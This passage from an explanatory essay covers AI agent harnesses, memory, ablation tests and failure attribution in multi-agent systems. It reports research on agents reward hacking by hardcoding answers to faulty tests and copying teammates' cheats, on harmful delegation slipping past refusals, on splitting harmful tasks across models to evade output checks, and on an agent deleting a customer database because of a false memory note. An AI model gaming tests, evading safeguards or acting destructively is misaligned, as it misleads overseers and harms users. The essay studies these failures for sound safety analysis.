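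CoALA also doesn't specify how long different memories should last. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a research finding should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of being corrected by a user yesterday should fade unless it turns into a lasting habit. CoALA puts the finding in semantic memory and the correction in episodic memory, but doesn't give separate rules for updating or forgetting them. Claude Code's notes raise the same problem, since they can record both facts about a project and corrections from the user.

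Anthropic has automated part of this work in Managed Agents, a separate product for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes a feature called dreaming, in which agents review past sessions, look for recurring mistakes and choose which memories to keep. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists dreaming as a research preview and the memory feature as a public beta. Dreaming resembles memory consolidation during human sleep, but it improves the saved memories without making the model more skilled. *MAPLE* (2026) takes a similar approach with separate sub-agents for memory, learning and personalisation. Its learning sub-agent also looks for patterns in past interactions without changing any weights.

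### Four tests of integration

A system that fits the CoALA framework has certain parts, but they may not be integrated. An evaluator can test separately whether the parts share information, learn together and depend on one another.

To test whether components share a workspace, an evaluator can give one of them a fact and see whether another uses it without being given it separately. Claude Code's main conversation passes easily, because file contents, test results and saved notes all arrive in the same context window. Its sub-agents do less well, because they normally start without the conversation. If a user mentions that a folder is off limits and the model then delegates a task, the sub-agent receives this instruction only if the model repeats it. A formal permission rule also applies to sub-agents. The user can also avoid the problem by starting a fork, a sub-agent that begins with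 a copy of the whole conversation.

The evaluator can test learning the same way, by correcting one component, starting a new session and checking whether the others behave differently. A correction in Claude Code's main conversation can become a note that affects every later session in the same project. But Explore starts without the user's CLAUDE.md files, so a lesson added to them wouldn't reach it directly. Developers can also give a sub-agent its own memory directory, which loads when that sub-agent runs. The sub-agent may then get better at its job without the rest of the system learning from it.

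Whether the parts were trained together is harder to judge from outside. Claude Code's parts communicate in text and structured tool requests, which other models can also produce, whereas the planner and controller in Figure's first Helix robot share a private code. A model may still have adapted to a particular harness if its developer trained it in that harness. An evaluator can look for this by renaming the tools or reformatting their results. If performance falls sharply even though the tools still do the same things, the model has probably learned to rely on the harness's details.

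The last test is to replace a component and measure what the system loses. A large loss indicates that the system depends on the original component. A small loss may mean that the replacement does the same job equally well, or that the system never needed that job done. Comparing the system with the original component, with the replacement and with neither would distinguish these two cases.

### One model in eight harnesses

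DeepSeek ran a replacement test of this kind on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model card, which AMAImedia reproduces, gives its scores in eight harnesses on two benchmarks: DeepSWE, which consists of software engineering problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of tasks in a command-line terminal. The scores are percentages of tasks completed:

| Harness | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
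| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The model worked well in all of the harnesses, including those that other companies had built around their own models. Most of the ability to do these tasks therefore comes from the model, and the harness is fairly replaceable.

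The harness still matters. On Terminal-Bench, the model failed 1.7 times as many tasks in the worst harness as in the best (15.9 per cent against 9.4 per cent). On DeepSWE, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 8.7 points, but changing the model made a bigger difference. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reports that the previous model scored 54.4 in the minimal version of DeepSeek Harness, 18.2 points below the new model in the same harness. On Terminal-Bench, the new model gained 7.9 points, not much more than the 6.5-point gap between harnesses.

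Two minimal harnesses, mini-SWE and the minimal version of DeepSeek Harness, took the top two places on both benchmarks. One explanation is that extra tools and instructions distract the model on tasks that don't need them. The most direct evidence for this comes from DeepSeek's own harness, where scores fell by 2.1 points on DeepSWE and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench between the minimal and standard versions. The other explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model in a minimal setting, so the larger harnesses were less familiar. According to the card, post-training used large numbers of synthetic agent tasks and environments, but it doesn't list the harnesses they ran in. Running another company's model in the same eight harnesses would help decide between the two explanations. If that model also did best in the minimal ones, distraction would be the better explanation.

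All eight harnesses connect the model to tools, so the comparison can't show how the model would do without a harness. It also provides almost no evidence about long-term memory, because each attempt was a separate task in its own run, with up to 500 steps and room for a million tokens. A harness that saved useful lessons would have had no later task in which to use them, and its memory features could only add to the instructions the model had to read. A short benchmark like this may therefore favour minimal harnesses over ones that would do better after a month on the same project.

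### Removing planners, checkers and memories

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports a 2026 attempt to find out which parts of a larger harness were useful. An engineer had built three agents that communicated by writing files. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator used the program as a customer would and reported faults.

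A single agent asked to build a tool for making retro video games produced one in which the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator was useful even though it was another instance of Claude, because the engineer found it easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the generator criticise its own work. Making the evaluator sceptical still took several rounds of adjustment, because early versions found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the program anyway.

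The engineer first tried to simplify the system all at once, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which change was responsible. Removing one component at a time gave clearer results:

| Component | What happened |
|---|---|
| Context resets, which clear the window and pass a written handover to a fresh agent | Essential with Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish early as the window filled, and unnecessary with Opus 4.5 |
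| Sprints, which limit the generator to one feature at a time | Unnecessary with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Still useful, since without it the generator built programs with fewer features |
| Evaluator | Useful for work near the limit of the model's ability, and otherwise a waste of money |

These observations are useful, but the evidence is limited. They come from a few expensive runs judged by one engineer, and the model changed along with the harness. To show that Opus 4.6 made sprints unnecessary, someone would have to run Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each several times with sprints and several times without.

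The public evidence for long-term memory is even weaker. A jc-aiwiki summary of a talk reports that the retailer Rakuten saw 90 per cent fewer first-pass mistakes after adding memory to its agents, and that Harvey, a legal software company, saw a sixfold rise in completed tasks on a legal benchmark with dreaming. These are customers' figures for a product, not controlled ablations. The sixfold rise is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could be a change from 5 to 30 per cent or from 15 to 90.

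A proper test wouldn't be hard to run, because users can turn off auto memory and leave the rest of Claude Code unchanged. An evaluator could give the agent 20 related tasks in one project under three conditions: with its own notes, with no notes, and with equally long notes from an unrelated project. The third condition would show whether the content of the notes mattered or just the presence of extra text. The main measure should be how often the agent repeats a mistake that someone has already corrected. Claude Code's "bare" mode is less suitable for this test because it disables hooks, skills, sub-agents and memory together.

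A fair test of sub-agents compares them with a single agent that has the same total token budget. A team that uses 20 times as many tokens as one short attempt should do better, and part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

### The global-workspace argument

Some philosophers apply a stricter idea of a shared workspace. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the mind has many specialised modules that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete to put information into a central workspace, which sends it to all the modules. Information in the workspace is conscious. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) argues that if this theory is correct, developers could easily build a conscious language agent. The argument depends on a claim about how such agents are organised, which is worth assessing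 even if the theory is wrong about consciousness.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set four conditions. First, the system must have modules that work in parallel. Second, the modules' outputs must compete to enter the workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the current contents of the workspace must influence which outputs get in. Third, the workspace must hold and process the information, including by making it more coherent. Fourth, the workspace must broadcast the results back to enough of the modules.

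They apply these conditions to the language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps its observations, beliefs, goals and plans in one long file called the memory stream. When an agent has to act, a retrieval function selects the entries that score highest for recency, importance and relevance. The agents fall short of the conditions because everything goes into the memory stream without competing for a place, and because they don't clearly have separate modules working in parallel.

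Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then describe a modified agent with one module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A competition function repeatedly selects the 10 most salient perceptions for the workspace, along with the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that have the highest combined scores for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace uses these items to plan and act, and sends results back to the belief module and the module for desires and plans. These modifications only require changing the software around an existing language model.

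Judged by the same conditions, Claude Code has a shared store but not much of a global workspace. Its sub-agents can work in parallel, and the model combines their results. But their summaries don't compete for entry to the context window, and most sub-agents start without its contents, so little is broadcast to them.

Critics propose stricter conditions. Butlin and colleagues require the workspace to have limited capacity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not stop being conscious, and that a developer could add a limit anyway. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) also questions whether a limit is essential, since a high-capacity system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. VanRullen and Kanai require training that teaches the workspace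 to translate between the modules' internal codes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject this requirement because the human workspace may not have learned that way. The requirement still has some appeal as a standard for integration, because the modules would have adapted to one another. Language agents use ordinary text as their common code, which makes their parts easier to replace.

Another objection is that about five artificial neurons could come close to meeting the four conditions, and nobody thinks such a small network is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to this objection and accept that consciousness may require something more, such as agency or a point of view. The objection also limits what the conditions can show about architecture, because they describe how information flows, and a system could meet them while learning nothing and doing very little.

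### Whether language agents already qualify

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* argues that language agents continue the classical tradition. Soar grew out of production systems, which apply rules for rewriting strings of symbols, such as a rule that turns *XYZ* into *XWZ*. A language model similarly extends a prompt *X* with a continuation *Y*, but it assigns a probability to every possible continuation instead of following a hand-written rule. Soar needed memories and a decision cycle to turn its rules into an agent, and a harness supplies both to a language model.

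The comparison is useful, but CoALA is too inclusive to settle whether an agent system is an integrated cognitive architecture. Its examples include SayCan, a robot system that only evaluates a fixed list of actions, and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. Neither has long-term memory. Claude Code has a stronger claim because the same loop runs in every version of the product and in its sub-agents, and it handles many kinds of task with a stable set of memories and actions. That makes it a cognitive architecture in the broad sense, but it falls short of Soar's standard because its experience changes only its files.

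Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, argue instead that a language model is a single mechanism similar to human procedural memory, the kind that lets a pianist play a practised piece. Adding document search doesn't supply the missing kinds of memory, because the retrieved text is just more input. They propose a separate learner that tracks which actions work for each user. For example, it might try several wordings of a message, record the responses and gradually use the most effective wording more often, while still testing others in case the user's preferences change. The language model would only turn the learner's output into fluent text.

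Their strongest point, about learning, still applies to Claude Code. Other parts of their argument are now less convincing. They say that language models can't reliably combine premises, which is hard to reconcile with current models solving competition mathematics problems. They also treat the model as one undivided mechanism, but Han and colleagues found that language and formal reasoning depend on largely different neurons. And a system with a separate learner isn't automatically more integrated. In their design, the learner passes its conclusions to the language model as a prefix to the prompt, much as Claude Code loads its notes.

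### Functions that move into the weights

A third view is that the boundary between model and harness keeps shifting, because developers train models to do what the harness used to do. Anthropic's engineer describes every component of a harness as an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and such assumptions go out of date. Two such components, context resets and sprints, became unnecessary within a few model releases.

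According to NVIDIA's figures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.3 per cent on DeepSWE in its preview version and 54.4 per cent in the July 2026 release. Gartner's *First Takes* reports that the two versions have the same architecture and size, and that DeepSeek redid the post-training. If the preview ran in a different harness, that could explain part of the gain. But the later model's scores varied by only 8.7 points across the eight harnesses, so most of the 47-point gain probably came from training.

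When a model takes over planning or checking from its harness, training may have spread the new ability across the same neurons that do everything else instead of creating a separate module. A system can therefore lose parts from its harness without gaining any in its weights. It may also become more integrated, since information can move more freely within one network than between agents that exchange files.

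Some functions are likely to stay outside the model. Liu and colleagues point out that separate code enforces Claude Code's permissions, so someone who manipulates the model can't use it to override them. Training the model to enforce its own permissions would remove that protection. Knowledge of a particular project is also likely to stay outside, because it changes from day to day and differs between users, and a text file is much easier to correct or delete than a fact in weights that all users share.

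## Tracing a failure in a system made of parts

When an agent system fails, the final output rarely shows why. The model may have reasoned badly, a tool may have returned the wrong file, or two parts that work well separately may work badly together. Developers can find the cause with experiments similar to the ablations researchers perform inside a network. These experiments are often easier on an agent system, because people can read most of what passes between its parts and can replace one part while leaving the others unchanged.

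### Kinds of fault

Suppose a travel assistant has a router that sends each request to a suitable agent, a planner that breaks it into steps, a memory that holds the customer's preferences, and tools that make bookings. If it books a hotel for the wrong night, there are four kinds of fault to consider:

| Where the fault lies | Example | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A part | The planner works out the wrong date for "the first Friday in April" | The planner makes the same mistake when it runs alone on the same input |
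| An interface | The planner writes 3 April as "03/04", and the booking tool reads this as 4 March | Both parts pass their own tests, and writing the month as a word fixes the booking |
| Routing | The router sends the request to an agent for train tickets, which uses the arrival date of the train | Sending the request to the hotel agent by hand fixes the booking |
| The combination | A new planner writes longer plans and a new memory loads longer notes, so the harness cuts the dates to make room | Restoring either the old planner or the old memory fixes the booking |

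An interface fault can easily be mistaken for bad reasoning. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, analysed the errors made by a system called AgentVerse using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On two of three benchmarks, 53 and 57 per cent of the errors occurred because the model didn't write its output in the required format. A developer who looked only at the scores might have switched to a model that was better at mathematics, when a parser that accepted more formats could have fixed many of the failures.

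Published classifications divide failures up differently. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced the best known, MAST. Its developers based it on a close study of 150 logs, then applied it to more than 1,600 from seven frameworks. It groups 14 types of failure under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that these three headings correspond to places where a developer can add checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for finishing.

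MAST leaves out many failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub into 65 types, and 63 per cent of the failures fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. But MAST divides coordination failures more finely than that paper does. The right categories also depend on the system. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of MAST's types, such as losing the conversation history, occur only when agents share a process, not when each agent keeps its own context.

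### From a failed run to a cause

The developer first has to reproduce the failure. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so the developer needs to measure the failure rate over repeated runs rather than rely on a single rerun. Even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 14 per cent. The developer should also save the model version, the prompts, the contents of memory and the tools' responses. Otherwise the reruns may test a different system from the one that failed.

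Next, the developer logs what crosses each interface, including what every part received. Many logs record only outputs, which makes a part that reasoned correctly from a bad input look the same as one that reasoned badly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this missing information in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, using 220 failures from three agent systems. An AI judge that could search the logs identified the failing step 17 per cent of the time when it had only the outputs, and 30 per cent of the time when it also had the inputs and the system's configuration.

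The developer then replaces one part at a time and reruns the system from that point. The replacement can be an older version of the part, but a correct output written by a person is often more informative. If the travel assistant succeeds with a handwritten plan, the fault probably lies in the planner or in something the planner received. If it still fails, a later part has a fault. When Chen and colleagues let their judge rerun the system to check its suspicions, its accuracy on steps rose only slightly, from 30 to 33 per cent, though the judge mostly tried changes to single steps.

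Replacing a part can fix a failure even if the original part wasn't faulty. For example, a new planner might write dates in full and avoid a bug in the booking tool, but the bug would still be there. To confirm the diagnosis, the developer can run the suspected part alone on the logged input and check whether it makes the mistake.

If no single replacement explains the failure, the developer replaces parts in pairs. This is also worth doing before releasing two upgrades together, even if each has passed its own tests.

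### When two upgrades make a system worse

Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks. A team has built a new planner and a new memory, and tests all four combinations:

| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 60% | 68% |
| New planner | 70% | 55% |

The planner alone adds 10 points and the memory alone adds 8. If the effects simply added up, the system with both would score 78 per cent. It scores 55, so the interaction between the two upgrades is:

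interaction = 55 − 70 − 68 + 60 = −23 points

Neither part would have a bug, so a team that tested them separately would approve both upgrades and release a system worse than the old one.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs than comparing two versions, because the estimate combines four noisy numbers. With 100 independent runs of each combination, the standard error of the interaction in this example is about 10 points, so the team would probably detect an interaction of −23 points. With 25 runs of each, the standard error is about 19 points, and the team could easily miss the problem. Running all four combinations on the same tasks usually reduces the noise.

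*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) proposes testing an agent's modules in every combination and giving each module a single score, its Shapley value. This is the average change the module makes over all the orders in which the modules could be added. In the example, the planner adds 10 points if it comes first and takes away 13 if it comes second (68 to 55), so its value is −1.5. The memory's value is −3.5, and together they account for the 5-point drop from 60 to 55. These values divide the blame fairly, but they make both upgrades look slightly harmful. The table of four results is more useful because it shows that either upgrade would be a good choice alone.

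Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found a similar pattern in a real experiment that tested all 32 combinations of five components on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scores out of 100 were 36.9 with tools alone, 39.9 with planning added, 41.2 with memory added instead, and 34.7 with both added. If the separate gains had added up, the score with both would have been 44.2, so the interaction was −9.5 points.

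This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from one run on 100 questions, and "planning" and "memory" were paragraphs of instructions in the prompt, not separate programs. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the interaction between the same two components was positive. Each lowered the score, but adding both lowered it only slightly more than adding memory alone. Liu also found that the separate effects of the five components explained 92 per cent of the variation in that model's scores, so interactions mattered much less. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores hardly varied between the combinations Liu tried. Severe interactions are possible, but a developer shouldn't assume they are common.

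Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six parts with two versions each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and ten parts have 1,024. With six parts, testing the old system, each new part alone and every pair of new parts takes only 22 tests. This could still miss a problem that appears only when three new parts are combined, so the developer has to choose further tests by looking for parts that compete for the same resource, such as space in the context window.

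### Checkers that miss the same errors

Developers often add a second checker in case the first misses something. If each checker misses 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 1 per cent of the time. If they are built on the same model, they may miss exactly the same errors, and then the second adds nothing and the joint rate is still 10 per cent. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

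both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of errors that each checker misses alone.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations between AI judges' errors by having the judges choose between pairs of answers where the better one was known. They built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, and by a standard formula the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

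GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors would both miss about 6 per cent of them.

Buying the second checker from another company may not help much. Among the leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open ones (0.07), but adding the small models to the panel didn't produce the most accurate majority vote, because they made many more mistakes. A second checker that works differently may help more, such as a program that compares a booking's date with the customer's original request.

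*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those figures exaggerate how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who, for unrelated reasons, answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

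Overlapping checkers also make replacement tests misleading. If a developer removes either of two identical checkers, the system performs just as well, but this doesn't show that it can do without both. The backup attention heads in GPT-2 present the same problem, and the solution is again to remove both parts together.

### How accurately people and models assign blame

Reading logs by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total finding the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

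Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. They asked GPT-4o to find it. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time, and another method identified the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the step about 11.6 per cent of the time.

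Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave logs from the same collection to newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Short logs have about 9 steps on average, and long ones about 29 in the later study:

| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
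| Random guessing | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53 | 13 | 54 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 31 | 20 | 34 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

The newer models are much better, but they still pick the wrong step in most long logs. The differences among them mean little. Zheng and colleagues appear, from their percentages, to have used only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 picked the right step in just one more of them than Opus 5. In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy at picking the right step fell to nearly zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps, and many current agents run for longer than that.

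Each log involves only a few agents, so naming the right one is easier than it seems. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 60 per cent of long logs but the right step in only 7 per cent, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A developer who relied on its explanation could fix something that wasn't broken. Totals over many failures are more reliable. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in one system, though they were often wrong about individual cases.

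Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a simple classifier trained on hidden states found the step in 48 per cent of short logs, compared with 14 per cent for the best prompt. They describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it says. But the classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may have picked up what failing steps in this collection tend to look like, which wouldn't require the model to have worked out the cause.

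Early mistakes are especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, Chen and colleagues' judge correctly identified 52 per cent of the failing steps that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A bad initial plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when another agent can't find what it was told to look for.

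Tracing a failure is difficult partly because the right answer depends on how its cause is defined. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checker fails to catch it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the research agent, because correcting its mistake would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. Both answers are useful, and a developer might well fix both parts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by asking judges to rank several possible causes and comparing their rankings with those of human experts.

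### False entries in lasting memory

All of these studies assume that the cause is somewhere in the log of the failed run, but an agent with lasting memory can fail because of a mistake it made in an earlier run. Suppose an agent misreads a file on Monday and saves the note "the staging database holds only test data". On Thursday, in a new session, it reads the note and deletes the database, which contained customer records. Thursday's log shows the agent acting sensibly on the information it had. The mistake is in Monday's log, and Monday's task may have succeeded.

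The false note can also affect tasks unrelated to Monday's and reach other agents that share the memory. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that when a weaker sub-agent handles a forged record, a strong model can give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right. Delegating the same work with an uncorrupted memory did no harm. The strong model would have passed a test of its resistance to such records if tested alone, so the paper concludes that the weakest agent determines how safe the system is.

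To trace a failure back through memory, a developer needs to know who wrote each entry, when, and on what evidence, and which entries the agent read during the failed run. Dated copies of the whole memory also help. The developer can rerun Thursday's task with the copy from the middle of the period, then search the earlier half if the task fails again or the later half if it succeeds. With 60 daily copies, repeating this finds the source in about six rounds. The method works if the failure persists once the false entry is there, but is less reliable if several entries cause the problem together.

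Deleting the false note may not be enough, because the agent may have written other notes that depend on it, and a feature that reorganises memories between sessions may have merged it into a summary. The developer therefore has to find everything written after the agent read the note, and also check the files the agent changed.

### Agents that cheat when they see others cheat

A shared record can change how an agent behaves even if everything in it is true. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told the agent not to write code to suit particular tests and to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent could still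 cheat by writing code that returned that wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which the harness marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. An evaluator who tested only agents working alone would have had little reason to expect the 94 per cent rate, although the weights and the rule against cheating were the same in teams.

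The team instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did, so being in a team was not itself the cause. A test of a single agent can therefore reveal some of the problem, if the agent sees the kind of instructions and records it would see in use.

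Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also suggests that agents learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. The safest response would be to remove rejected cheats from the record, but Vaid didn't test this.

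In networks of 256 agents where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent if honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the warning came before the system had marked the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it came after the system had accepted it.

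The tendency to cheat did not always last, and written notes evidently passed on much less of it than the full context did. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

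These results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a test that honest code could not pass. Models also respond differently to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

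### Harm from combinations of safe models

Division of labour can cause similar problems without any bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks at an imaginary consultancy and an imaginary software company. The teams achieved their business goals more effectively but followed ethical guidelines less closely. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a problem tended to overlook constraints on the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't.

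*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) examined models that refused harmful requests when asked directly. When one model could delegate work to another, responsibility was spread between them and harmful requests got through. Making responsibility traceable reduced harmful delegation by a DeepSeek model from 65 to 6 per cent. But it raised the rate at which GPT-5 fully carried out harmful tasks from 37 to 53 per cent, so a safeguard that works with one model can increase harm when a developer substitutes another.

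The parts don't have to belong to a single product. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can divide a harmful task so that a capable model does only difficult work that looks harmless, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards does the rest. The capable model never produces anything that a test of its own outputs would flag. On one set of programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither exceeded about 3 per cent alone. Dividing the task but using the same model throughout hardly helped, so the result depended on combining the two. These models are old and GPT-4 judged the results, but the argument doesn't depend on the particular models.

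"Safe" in these studies means that a model usually refuses harmful requests or follows its guidelines in a particular test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that none of the studies it cites on groups of agents established that each agent was perfectly aligned beforehand. Some of the harm may therefore come from flaws the models already had, which only show up in a new setting. For someone approving a system, the practical conclusion is the same, because tests of the separate models didn't find those flaws.

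### What modular design does for safety analysis

The main benefit of modular design is that people can inspect what passes between the parts. They can read a planner's instructions to a tool, whereas decoding the same information inside a network would take a study. They can also remove a tool or a memory entry, see what changes, and trust the result more than if they had deleted knowledge from weights. Even a component built to be separate, such as Engram's lookup table, can be hard to test this way if the model has never trained without it. Developers can also replace a weak checker without retraining the rest of the system.

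These benefits depend on interfaces that people can read. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaced the text that agents exchange with learned numerical links. The agents stayed the same, but their responses to harmful requests changed substantially, even when the links were trained only on harmless data. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the messages or by testing the agents separately. Training the links for safety reduced the harmful responses, so a system can also be repaired at its interfaces.

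Each new part also adds connections to log and test. Six parts that all communicate with one another have 15, and a seventh adds six more. Sending all communication through one central model reduces the number of connections, but a fault in that model then affects the whole system.

Responsibility can become diffuse among people as well as agents. One company may supply the model, another the harness and a third the tools, and each may show that its part passed every test. In the example of the planner and the memory, both suppliers would be right to say that their parts passed. Somebody has to be responsible for the combination, and that person needs access to logs from all the parts.

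*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that current standards audit models in isolation but certify whole systems. It also argues that evaluations of individual models target the wrong object. This second claim is too strong, because many faults lie in a single part and testing that part takes the least work, though such tests can't certify the system.

Evaluations also go out of date because parts are easy to replace. Developers learn little about a new planner and memory from a safety test of the old ones. Even if the developer changes nothing, a supplier may update a model. Jones and colleagues add that a new model from an unrelated company can create new ways to misuse an old one, so developers should keep testing after release.

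Repeating every test after every change would remove much of the advantage of modular design. A reasonable compromise is to test the new part alone, then test it with each part it exchanges information with, and then repeat the most important safety tests on the whole system. Developers should store each result with a list of the versions that produced it, including the prompts and a copy of the memory. Otherwise, a year later, nobody will know whether the combination in use has been tested.

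## Estimating whether future models will be more modular

DeepSeek published its paper on Engram, the lookup memory, in January 2026. In April, DeepSeek's model card for V4 did not list Engram among the architecture's new components. V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 196 billion Engram parameters.

Other companies built similar memories in the same year. In January, Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduced LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan with over 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in lookup tables. In August, Alibaba's Qwen team described Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Google uses a simpler table, called per-layer embeddings, with entries for single tokens instead of short phrases. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026),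 only the two smallest Gemma 4 models have one.

| Model | Experts | Lookup memory | Other separate parts, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | Yes | Over 30 billion parameters | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | None listed | Draft module |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | No | 2.3 and 2.8 billion | Vision encoder, audio encoder, draft module |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | None | Draft module |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Only in the 26B | None | Vision encoder, draft module |
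| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 512 per layer | 51 billion | Draft module |
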